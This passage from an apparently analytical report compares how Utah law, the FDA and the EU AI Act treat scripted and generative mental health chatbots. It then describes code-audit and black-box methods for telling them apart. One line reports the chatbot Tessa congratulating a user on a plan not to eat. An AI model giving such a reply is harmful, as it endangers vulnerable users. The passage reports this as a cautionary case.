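The supplier of a scripted product can't use the affirmative defence either, because it covers only products that meet the law's definition of a mental health chatbot. The defence applies to claims of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under the state's licensing law. To qualify, a supplier must file a safety policy with the state and follow it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development and how the supplier tests the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards. The tests are supposed to ensure that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy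 with a licensed therapist.

This defence does not protect suppliers from the chatbot law's own fines, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* lists it under enforcement. A supplier with an excellent policy can still be fined $2,500 for an unlabelled advertisement. The defence is also separate from the safe harbour for clear disclosure that appears beside it in the Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025).

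### Intended use at the FDA

Under the FDA's main test, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition, whether its replies are scripted or generated. The agency then sets requirements according to risk. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), a background paper for the 6 November meeting, gives the example of software that offers psychiatric patients a "skill of the day" when they feel anxious. This software is a medical device, but the FDA doesn't currently enforce the requirements for it because the risk is low.

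Software without AI can still need authorisation. By the time of the meeting, the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices without AI, most of them available only on prescription. It had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none for mental health.

The background paper describes generative products as different because they can "provide unbounded outputs for a set of inputs". This is one reason the FDA wants to oversee them throughout their use and not just before they go on sale. Unbounded output is close to the idea of an output set too large for anyone to read.

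The paper is for discussion only, so the phrase is not a legal test, and it would need more precise wording to become one. ELIZA's open slots also allow unlimited outputs, and a language model can be predictable in one sense. The paper's glossary defines a "locked model" as one that doesn't change with use and always gives the same output for the same input. A language model without random sampling could fit that definition, yet a reviewer still couldn't list its replies to every message users might send.

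The FDA asked its advisory committee to consider a language model that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee wanted the following evidence before such a device went on sale:

- trials that compare the device with something stronger than a waiting list
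- few exclusions, so that participants resemble real patients
- outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, including how well patients function
- the rate at which the device misses safety events
- stepwise evaluation that begins with a clinician overseeing the device

The Tessa and Therabot trials would both fall short on the first point because each used a waiting-list control. Measuring missed events also takes a large sample. To show that a device misses fewer than 1% of crises, a developer needs about 300 independent crisis conversations without a miss, by the same calculation as for clean tests of a generative component.

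The committee wanted the manufacturer to monitor the device once it was on sale for changes in performance, overuse, and drift towards uses outside its original purpose. It considered sale without a prescription much riskier, and autonomous diagnosis riskier still. For these products, the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) mentions long trials by independent investigators and evidence that the device performs as well without human involvement as with it. The committee also wanted stricter standards for products meant for children.

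This meeting changed no rules, because an advisory committee can't make them. The agency's official record of the meeting, signed in late December 2025, contains recommendations but no decision on how to regulate generative devices.

### Inference in the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, so a system can qualify without producing any text. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

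The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on this definition in February 2025. Under the guidelines, a system that has learned from data how to produce its outputs will usually count as AI. Some systems that haven't learned from data also count, such as expert systems that draw conclusions from facts and rules encoded by human specialists. A system can therefore still be covered by the Act even if people wrote all its rules. A chatbot that prints a fixed reply for each menu button is almost certainly not covered, while one that draws conclusions from hundreds of hand-written medical rules might be. The Commission gives no complete list and expects each system to be assessed individually.

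The exclusion for rules written "solely" by humans doesn't literally fit Lango and Dušek's rule-based program, because a language model wrote its code. But it is doubtful whether the program infers anything in the Act's sense.

A later part of the Act does distinguish generated text from other output. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate synthetic text have a separate duty, with some exceptions, to mark that text in a machine-readable way. A learned classifier that picks canned replies comes under the first duty but generates no text to mark.

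### Four products compared

The table applies the three sets of rules to four imaginary mental health products. The entries are readings of the texts, not rulings by a court or regulator.

| Product | Utah's chatbot law | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canned meditation guide | Exempt | Outside, if it only follows fixed rules written by people | A device only if the maker intends it for a medical purpose |
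| Learned classifier that selects canned replies | Exempt | AI system | Same test |
| Language model whose drafts a clinician approves in advance | Probably outside, but "limited" oversight has no definition | AI system if the model runs in the product | Same test, with clinician involvement relevant to risk |
| Script with one generated answer feature | Covered if the feature is used for therapist-like conversation | AI system | Same test, and the new feature may need review |

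The meditation guide is the easiest case. Utah names guided meditations in its exemption, and the EU is unlikely to treat a stored recording as AI. The FDA's view depends more on the maker's claims than on the recording, so the same ten minutes of breathing exercises could be a wellness product if the maker offers them for relaxation and a medical device if the maker offers them to treat panic disorder.

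Utah and EU law differ most clearly on a chatbot that uses a trained classifier to choose among scripted replies. Utah law exempts the chatbot because users receive only scripted output, but EU law counts it as an AI system because it learned from data how to choose. If the developers replaced the classifier with a short list of keywords, the chatbot would probably no longer count as an AI system in the EU, even if users received exactly the same replies.

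A language model might draft a few hundred replies before launch, with the product sending only those a clinician had approved. In Utah this would count as scripted output, since the exemption doesn't require a human author. In the EU, whether the Act applied would depend on how the finished product chose among the stored replies. If it used fixed, hand-written rules, it might fall outside the Act, even though an AI system wrote its text.

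In the other arrangement, the model drafts a reply to each message and a clinician approves it before the user sees it. This is clearly an AI system under EU law. Under Utah law it may not be generative AI, because the clinician's oversight is more than limited, at least on paper. Suppose 1,000 users each receive 20 replies a day, and the clinician spends 30 seconds on each reply. That takes about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A company with two clinicians could still say that a clinician approved every reply, but each reply would get about three seconds on average. At the November meeting, a member of the FDA's committee asked how regulators could stop companies from meeting a human-oversight requirement with too few staff. Chase Chick, the head of an AI counselling company, replied that the rules must require enough licensed professionals for the number of users.

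The script with one generated feature resembles Tessa after its upgrade. A feature that answers questions about eating and body image would probably bring the whole chatbot, including its scripted lessons, under Utah's law, because the law applies to the product rather than to each component. A feature that only explains how to reset a password would end the exemption but wouldn't amount to therapist-like conversation. The statute is unclear about features between these two, such as one that recommends which lesson to take next and explains why.

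The manufacturer of an FDA-authorised device can describe planned changes in advance in a "predetermined change control plan", and other significant changes may need a new application. Through these filings, the agency would learn of a new generative feature from the manufacturer rather than from users' screenshots.

### Regulating by mechanism or by risk

A bright line between scripted and generated output reflects what people can check. A reviewer can read a script in full before release, so a legislature can reasonably ask less of its supplier. The line also reduces the cost of compliance. At the FDA meeting, the head of a small software company described how hard it is for firms like his to meet the regulatory and financial demands of bringing a health product to market. An exemption for scripts spares the maker of a meditation app most of that work. It also gives companies a reason to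 keep their text readable, and somebody in the company has to notice when a generated feature is added, because the addition has legal consequences.

Scripted output can also cause harm. The chatbot Tessa congratulated a user on a plan not to eat, in words that people had written in advance. Utah's exemption for scripted output also doesn't require anyone to have read the script, so a company could have a language model write 10,000 replies, store them unread and send them as canned text.

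The FDA's committee preferred a framework with risk tiers. Andrew Trister of Verily, a health technology company, suggested borrowing from the six levels of automation used for self-driving cars, so that regulators could distinguish wellness coaching from fully autonomous diagnosis. Under this approach, regulators could apply light rules to a language model in one product and strict rules to the same model in another. A scripted treatment for severe depression would also need strong evidence.

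Risk is hard to define because it depends on who uses a product and why. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, told the meeting that generative wellness products such as the company's app, Ash, can remain low risk under existing guidance. He said the company repeatedly tells users that Ash can't diagnose them. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research organisation, considered the distinction between wellness tools and mental health devices flawed. A vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis, and she doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed warnings.

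Zuckerman's argument is more convincing for products that invite people to discuss their distress, because a company can change its marketing quickly and much the same people will still use the chatbot. Hull's argument is still persuasive for products that do very little, such as a daily breathing exercise, where strict rules would mostly add cost.

Utah's laws consider risk as well as how a product produces language, though the state's definition alone suggests only the latter. The chatbot law applies only to therapist-like products, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes the state's 2025 laws as "targeted and risk-based". Another of those laws requires businesses to disclose generative AI when a consumer asks or when an interaction is "high-risk", such as one that collects sensitive information and involves a significant medical or financial decision. These laws don't cover scripted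 products, however vulnerable their users are.

It would make more sense for lawmakers to decide which products to regulate based on risk, and what evidence of compliance to require based on how the product produces its replies. The rules on data, advertising and disclosure could then cover every chatbot that offers therapist-like conversation. To show that a scripted chatbot is safe, its supplier could submit the complete script and tests of how the program chooses replies. The supplier of a generative chatbot would need to provide large samples of its output, including crisis conversations, and monitor it after release. If a product combined scripted and generative components, its supplier would have to provide both kinds of evidence, along with records of which component produced each reply.

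## How to test an unknown component

A supplier that wants to prove its chatbot is scripted can hand over the script. A buyer or regulator who doubts the supplier may only have access to the chat window. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1950s about how much a conversation can reveal about the program producing it.

### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Block imagined a machine that converses sensibly for an hour using only canned text. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which the machine's side makes sense. When the user types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the second one. After the user's next sentence, it picks a conversation that matches all three sentences so far and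 prints the fourth. A more compact version stores a tree, with a branch for everything the user might type and one reply on each branch.

Block wanted to show that sensible conversation doesn't prove intelligence, since the machine in his example "has the intelligence of a toaster". The example is also a problem for classifying a component by talking to it, because if a script can hold a fitting reply to every message, no reply is evidence that the component isn't scripted.

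One objection to Block's machine, which stores every sensible conversation in advance, is that it would be too large to build. Block considered an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and about 100 sentences an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ hour-long conversations. He replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. An assessor deals with real products, so the objection still applies here.

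The computer scientist Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long such a machine could last. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about five bits of information, which comes to 16.7 bits a second. Each extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by 2¹⁶·⁷, or about 100,000. If the store holds N bits and spends only one bit on each conversation, it runs out after T seconds:

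T = log₂(N) / 16.7

A store that filled the universe and held one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, would hold roughly 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits, enough for 37 seconds of conversation. Ten times the radius would add 0.6 seconds. The limit falls to about 27 seconds because the machine can't fetch its replies faster than light. At a more realistic density of one terabit per cubic centimetre, a store one mile in radius would hold enough for 5.6 seconds. A five-minute conversation, the length Jones and Bergen used in their Turing tests, would need 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ bits, or about 10¹⁵⁰⁵.

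McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, counted what a user can type in a single turn. He allowed 500 characters, made up mostly of 10,000 common words, and still arrived at about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages. The observable universe contains only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ Planck volumes, so the machine couldn't even store its replies to the user's first message. (For 50 turns McDermott gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but 367 × 50 is 18,350.)

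McDermott also disputes the toaster comparison. Suppose a program modelled Aunt Bertha accurately. A compiler could work out its reply to every possible first message in advance, then to every possible second message, and so on until only a table was left. The program's behaviour would never change, and McDermott sees no step at which its intelligence would disappear. Someone could answer that many steps might together remove the intelligence even if no single step does. On either view, the table and the program give the same replies for the whole hour, so no conversation within that hour can tell them apart.

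A company can have a language model answer 10,000 expected questions, store the answers and switch the model off. The system then returns canned text that sounds generated until someone asks a question outside that set.

### Why a script can outlast the bound

Shieber's bound applies to a table that stores a fitting reply to every message. ELIZA can answer any message with PLEASE GO ON, which takes up only twelve bytes, so it could keep replying for all five minutes of a Turing test.

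Block suggested that a small number of stored trees, plus tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people. McDermott rejects this and insists that the imagined table be complete. He calls the programs entered in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest modelled on the Turing test, "ridiculously easy to expose". They played zany characters, asked judges questions to get them talking about themselves, and printed long canned passages to use up time. Interviews usually lasted five minutes, and the organisers asked judges not to probe too sharply.

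A long conversation rules out a complete lookup table but not a script that deflects questions. To rule out the script as well, a tester has to ask questions whose correct answers would be wrong for almost any other question.

If a conversation is restricted enough, scripted replies can fit every user choice. For example, a chatbot that offers six menu buttons at each of five turns needs at most 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 + 7,776 = 9,330 replies, and a company could write them all.

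*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) explains why a modest number of good questions can reveal so much. It compares testing to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If most of the darts land on red, most of the board is probably red. Similarly, if a component could answer no more than half of all possible questions sensibly, its chance of answering at least 75% of k randomly chosen questions sensibly would be below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Storing answers to half of all possible questions is about as hard as building Block's machine, even though storing answers to 100 is easy.

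A tester can create questions by combining details at random from lists that the developers have never seen. Nobody can sample evenly from everything a person might ask, but this method comes close enough for practical purposes.

### With access to the code

An assessor can settle most cases faster by reading the code than by talking to the component, as long as it is the code that users are running. The assessor first needs the version number of the live product, then the source code and settings for that version.

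Most products have several lines of code that send text to the user, for ordinary replies, errors, reminders and crisis notices. The assessor traces each one back to the source of its text. If it leads to a file of prepared replies, that path is scripted, and the assessor reads the file and lists every slot along with what can fill it. The assessor also flags any slot that accepts the user's own words, because ELIZA's echoes showed that the template alone doesn't show the finished reply.

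Then come the model calls. A language model may run inside the product or on another company's servers, so searching the code for the names of well-known models isn't enough. The assessor also has to check every request that brings text back from outside, and then see what the code does with that text:

- If the code shows the text to the user, the replies are generated, even if a filter checks them first.
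- If the code turns the text into commands, as CALM does, the model only interprets.
- If the code accepts only entries from an approved list, as Smart Reply does, the replies are scripted although a neural network chooses them.

Some calls to a language model run only when a setting is on, and that setting is off by default or on for only a few customers. An assessor who reads the code but not the settings can easily mistake scripted output for generated output, or the reverse.

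The change log shows when each model call went live, and so which trials and transcript reviews tested the current component. If the supplier can change replies from its own servers without releasing a new version, the log has to cover those changes too.

Finally, the assessor should run the product with every model call blocked and send it a few hundred messages. A scripted system will reply as usual, while a generative one will show an error or fall back on canned text. In a mixed system, some messages will get their usual reply and others will fail, which shows which replies depend on the model. The test also catches mistakes in the reading. If a reply that the assessor thought was generated still arrives, it came from a stored copy or by a route that the assessor missed.

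### Without access

An outside tester has to choose the prompts. A supplier's transcript is poor evidence because the supplier may have picked topics the program handles well. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo" and notes that even someone who watches the conversation live can't tell whether the questions were a surprise. Published test questions are also weak evidence because developers can prepare for them.

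In this imaginary example, a tester examines a garden centre's chatbot in six steps, saving the exact text, time and delay of every reply.

1. Repeat one prompt. The tester asks "When should I plant garlic?" twenty times, each time in a new session, and then five times in a single session. The two series can differ, because ELIZA remembers its place in a cycle of replies and a language model reads the earlier turns.

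2. Paraphrase it. "What month do the cloves go in?" asks the same thing without the word "garlic" or "plant". A keyword rule may miss it. A learned classifier may recognise it and still send the same canned reply.

3. Change one detail. The tester now asks about garlic in a pot on a windy balcony. The detail should be one that changes the advice, since a template can repeat "balcony" without using it.

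4. Use an invented word. For example: "I call my garlic bed the florrick. Should I water the florrick in January?" A good reply treats the florrick as a place where garlic grows. A reply such as "Tell me more about the florrick" shows only that the program has an open slot.

5. Combine two unrelated constraints. The tester might ask for advice on planting garlic that fits a gardener who can't kneel and uses a comparison with packing a suitcase. If the tester draws the plant, the gardener's difficulty and the comparison from lists of 100 each, there are a million combinations. A company that had prepared 1,000 of them would have a one in a thousand chance of having the right one.

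6. Refer back several turns. "Would your first piece of advice work in the florrick too?" is better than "What's my name?" McDermott describes how a script can save a name such as "Pradeep" in a storage location and print it later, so remembering a name is weak evidence. Few developers will have made a slot for the relation between an old piece of advice and a florrick.

The table shows what each kind of system should typically do.

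| Step | Rules and templates | Retrieval from a large store | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a prompt | One reply, or a few that recur | The same stored reply | Same advice, usually in new words |
| Paraphrase it | Same reply word for word, or a fallback such as "I don't understand" | The same reply or a similar stored one | Same advice in new words |
| Change a detail | Ignores the detail or copies it into a slot | May find a reply written for a different case | Adjusts the advice |
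| Invented word | Fallback or echo | Ignores the word | Uses it with the meaning given |
| Two unrelated constraints | Meets one at most | Meets both only by luck | Usually meets both |
| Refer back | Returns a saved value | Often ignores earlier turns | Applies the earlier content to the new question |

A mixed system's behavior can match the second column at one step and the fourth at the next, so the tester should keep the result for each prompt and not average them into one score. Fixed notices from a filter should also be recorded separately.

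Several testers with separate accounts can learn more than one tester can by comparing the responses they receive. McDermott points out that a table-lookup machine can pass a Turing test only if the judges don't compare notes, because the same table governs every conversation. If five people ask different questions about roses and all receive the same forty-word paragraph, they have almost certainly found stored text.

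### Masking the slots

Two replies from the same template can look different to a computer. Suppose the garden centre's chatbot also tracks orders, and it sends these messages:

- "Thanks, Priya. Order 4471 will arrive on Tuesday."
- "Thanks, Tom. Order 902 will arrive on Friday."
- "Thanks, Mary Ann. Order 88 will arrive on Monday."

They are three different replies if counted as whole strings, as Holtz counted messages on Moltbook. The assessor wants to recover the one template behind them: "Thanks, [name]. Order [number] will arrive on [day]."

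The assessor first undoes any pronoun swaps, as with ELIZA's replies, then masks whatever the tester supplied and any values that could come from a record, such as names, numbers, dates and prices. A program then groups replies that share many words and lines them up so that matching words are in the same column. The program has to allow gaps because "Mary Ann" takes up two places where "Tom" takes up one. Columns where every reply has the same word are probably fixed text, and columns where the words vary are candidate slots.

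An assessor who masks too many words can mistake ordinary English for a scripted template. "I'm sorry to hear about your roses" and "I'm glad to hear about your tomatoes" both fit "I'm [word] to hear about your [word]", but they may only share a common English construction. Masking whole word classes is worse, because it produces part-of-speech templates, which are common in both human writing and language model output.

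One safeguard is to accept a slot only if the same long stretch of fixed text appears around at least three different fillers. Another is to work out the masking rules on half the sample and apply them unchanged to the other half. If the rules fit the first half by accident rather than describing a real template, many replies in the second half will need new forms.

Long replies also need masking sentence by sentence. A script that builds each reply from an opening, a tip and a closing line, with ten versions of each, can produce 1,000 different replies from only 30 sentences. In a sample of 500 replies, most whole replies will look new, but each sentence will appear 50 times on average.

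### Estimating the forms that have not appeared

After masking, the assessor has a list of forms and wants to know how much of the component's output the list misses. Simple counting can't show this because, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains, it assigns all the probability to items already in the sample and none to unseen ones.

Alan Turing and the statistician Irving J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Their estimate, now called the Good–Turing rule, is short:

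unseen share ≈ number of forms seen exactly once / number of replies in the sample

The unseen share is the probability that the next reply will have a form that isn't in the sample. If you set one reply aside, its form is missing from the others only if it appears once in the sample. Any of the replies could have come last, so the share of replies whose form appears only once estimates how often the last reply would have been new. The rule needs no assumption about how common the different forms are.

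In an invented sample of 500 replies from one component, masking leaves 38 forms. Thirty-six occur at least twice and two occur once, so the unseen share is 2/500, or 0.4%. In an invented sample of 500 replies from a second component, 480 have forms that occur only once, and the other 20 are greetings and goodbyes in a few repeated forms, so the unseen share is 480/500, or 96%. Of the next 1,000 replies each component gives to similar prompts, about four from the first and about 960 from the second should have new forms.

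The first estimate is rough because it is based on only two replies. If the true share were 1%, samples of 500 would contain an average of five forms seen only once, but about one sample in eight would contain two or fewer. The assessor should read the two replies closely, because they may be rare templates or the first sign of a generative component.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) states the rule for independent samples and reports that its average error shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size. Five hundred replies from one long conversation aren't independent, since each depends on the turns before it. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of prompt in the sample, so an assessor who sends 500 questions about garlic gets an estimate only for replies about garlic.

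A better plan is to keep a separate count for each kind of prompt. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses the Good–Turing rule this way to estimate the chance that another request to a particular source will produce something new and interesting. The garden centre's tester could begin with 50 questions each about orders, plants, complaints and topics unrelated to the shop. If the unseen share is near zero for orders and 70% for complaints, the next batch should be mostly complaints.

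The unseen share measures the variety of forms, so it can't classify a component by itself, just as the diversity scores in the E2E Challenge couldn't. The script with 1,000 equally likely combinations would score about 61% if the assessor counted whole replies, and close to zero if the assessor counted sentences. A retrieval system that chose evenly from 100,000 stored replies would score about 99.5%. Its sample of 500 would probably contain one or two exact repeats, and a long, unusual sentence that comes back word for word after an unrelated question strongly suggests that the sentence was stored. But a language model with strict instructions may give nearly the same short answer every time and score very low.

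### False signals

Varied output may come from a script that chooses among templates at random. If a script has five equally likely replies to a prompt, twenty repetitions of the prompt will produce all five about 94% of the time. Once all five have appeared, more repetitions produce no new forms, whereas a language model that varies its wording usually keeps producing them.

A language model may also repeat its replies. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt in a new session will usually produce the same reply. Some products also cache earlier replies and send them again when a prompt recurs. A small change to the prompt gets past a cache that needs an exact match, but some caches also accept similar prompts. A better test is to change the prompt so that the old answer would be wrong,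 such as by asking about garlic on a windowsill instead of in a field. If the advice changes in several places to fit the windowsill, the component probably composed it.

A program that produces identical output across sessions can still vary its output within one. McDermott gives the example of a program that plays several games of tic-tac-toe with a judge. Even without randomness, it can open the second game differently because it remembers the first. So new wording on the fifth repetition in one session doesn't prove that the component uses randomness, let alone that it generates language.

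A language model reciting memorised text, such as a well-known poem or a standard warning, looks like a program printing from a file. Prompts with familiar answers therefore can't distinguish the two. The florrick question is more useful because nobody is likely to have written its answer before.

A person may also be typing the replies. Block contrasts his machine with a two-way radio, which replies sensibly only because someone at the other end hears the questions, and with a supposed machine of long ago that had a small person hidden inside. A hidden operator will pass the tests with the invented word and the unrelated constraints, so passing them rules out a pure script but doesn't show that a language model wrote the reply. Speed and volume help distinguish a model from an operator, because no person can write 300 careful words in four seconds or hold fifty conversations at once. Slow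 replies are weaker evidence of a human operator, since a developer can add a delay to imitate typing.

Response time is also a weak clue to whether text is scripted. McDermott notes that Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a machine that imitated her would have to store the pauses along with the words. Canned text often takes the same time to arrive whatever its length, while generated text usually takes longer if there is more of it. But a busy server can hide the difference, and some products display stored text one word at a time.

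A chatbot may also forward messages to a system the tester doesn't know about. Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other, and so seems brilliant without knowing much chess. A chatbot can likewise pass every question to another company's model. The product's own code may then contain only fixed rules, even though every word users read is generated. An assessor should count the remote model as a component of the product.

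The most dangerous false signal comes from a generative component that runs only on rare inputs. If it answers 1% of messages, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it (0.99¹⁰⁰). Even after 500 messages without a generated reply, it could still be answering about 0.6% of messages, by the same calculation as the bound on failure rates. Larger samples help, but it takes less effort to test inputs for which a developer would have wanted the feature, such as questions outside Tessa's script. For the garden centre, these probably include questions outside the catalogue, long complaints, messages in other languages and the turn after a customer says the answer didn't help.

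### Uneven evidence

Apt replies are stronger evidence than repeated ones. Suppose a pure script would give a fitting answer to a fresh combination of constraints 1% of the time, and a language model 80% of the time. These figures are invented, and 1% is high for a script. Each fitting answer would then multiply the odds of a language model by 80, and three independent ones would multiply them by 80³, or 512,000. An assessor who initially thought a script 1,000 times more likely would then think a language model about 500 times more likely.

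The calculation only works if the combinations are new and the fitting answers are specific. Three prompts that differ by one word are closer to one test than to three. The reply "That sounds like a challenge, but you can do it!" would fit nearly anyone, including the gardener who can't kneel. A second person who doesn't know which prompt produced which reply can check whether the replies are specific by trying to match them to the prompts.

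If the same prompt returns the same reply 100 times, the component could be a pure script or a mixed system that sends this prompt to a script and others to a language model. Another thousand repetitions wouldn't show which. Repetition can show that a particular reply is probably stored, especially if the reply stays the same after changes that should have altered it, but it gives no information about untried prompts.

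Failure on the harder steps is also ambiguous, because a weak language model may ignore one of two constraints, and a strong one may have instructions to discuss only gardening and decline anything else with a standard sentence. The constraints should therefore stay within the product's subject, as in the kneeling gardener example. A request to a gardening product for a poem about tax law would fall outside it.

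If testing from outside produces generated replies, and hidden human operators are implausible, an assessor can reasonably report that the product contains a generative component and list the kinds of prompt that reached it. If no generated replies appear, the assessor should report the number and kinds of prompts tried and the largest share of generated replies the sample could have missed, but shouldn't call the product scripted. To make that claim, the assessor needs the code, the settings and the change log, and the claim holds only for the version examined.
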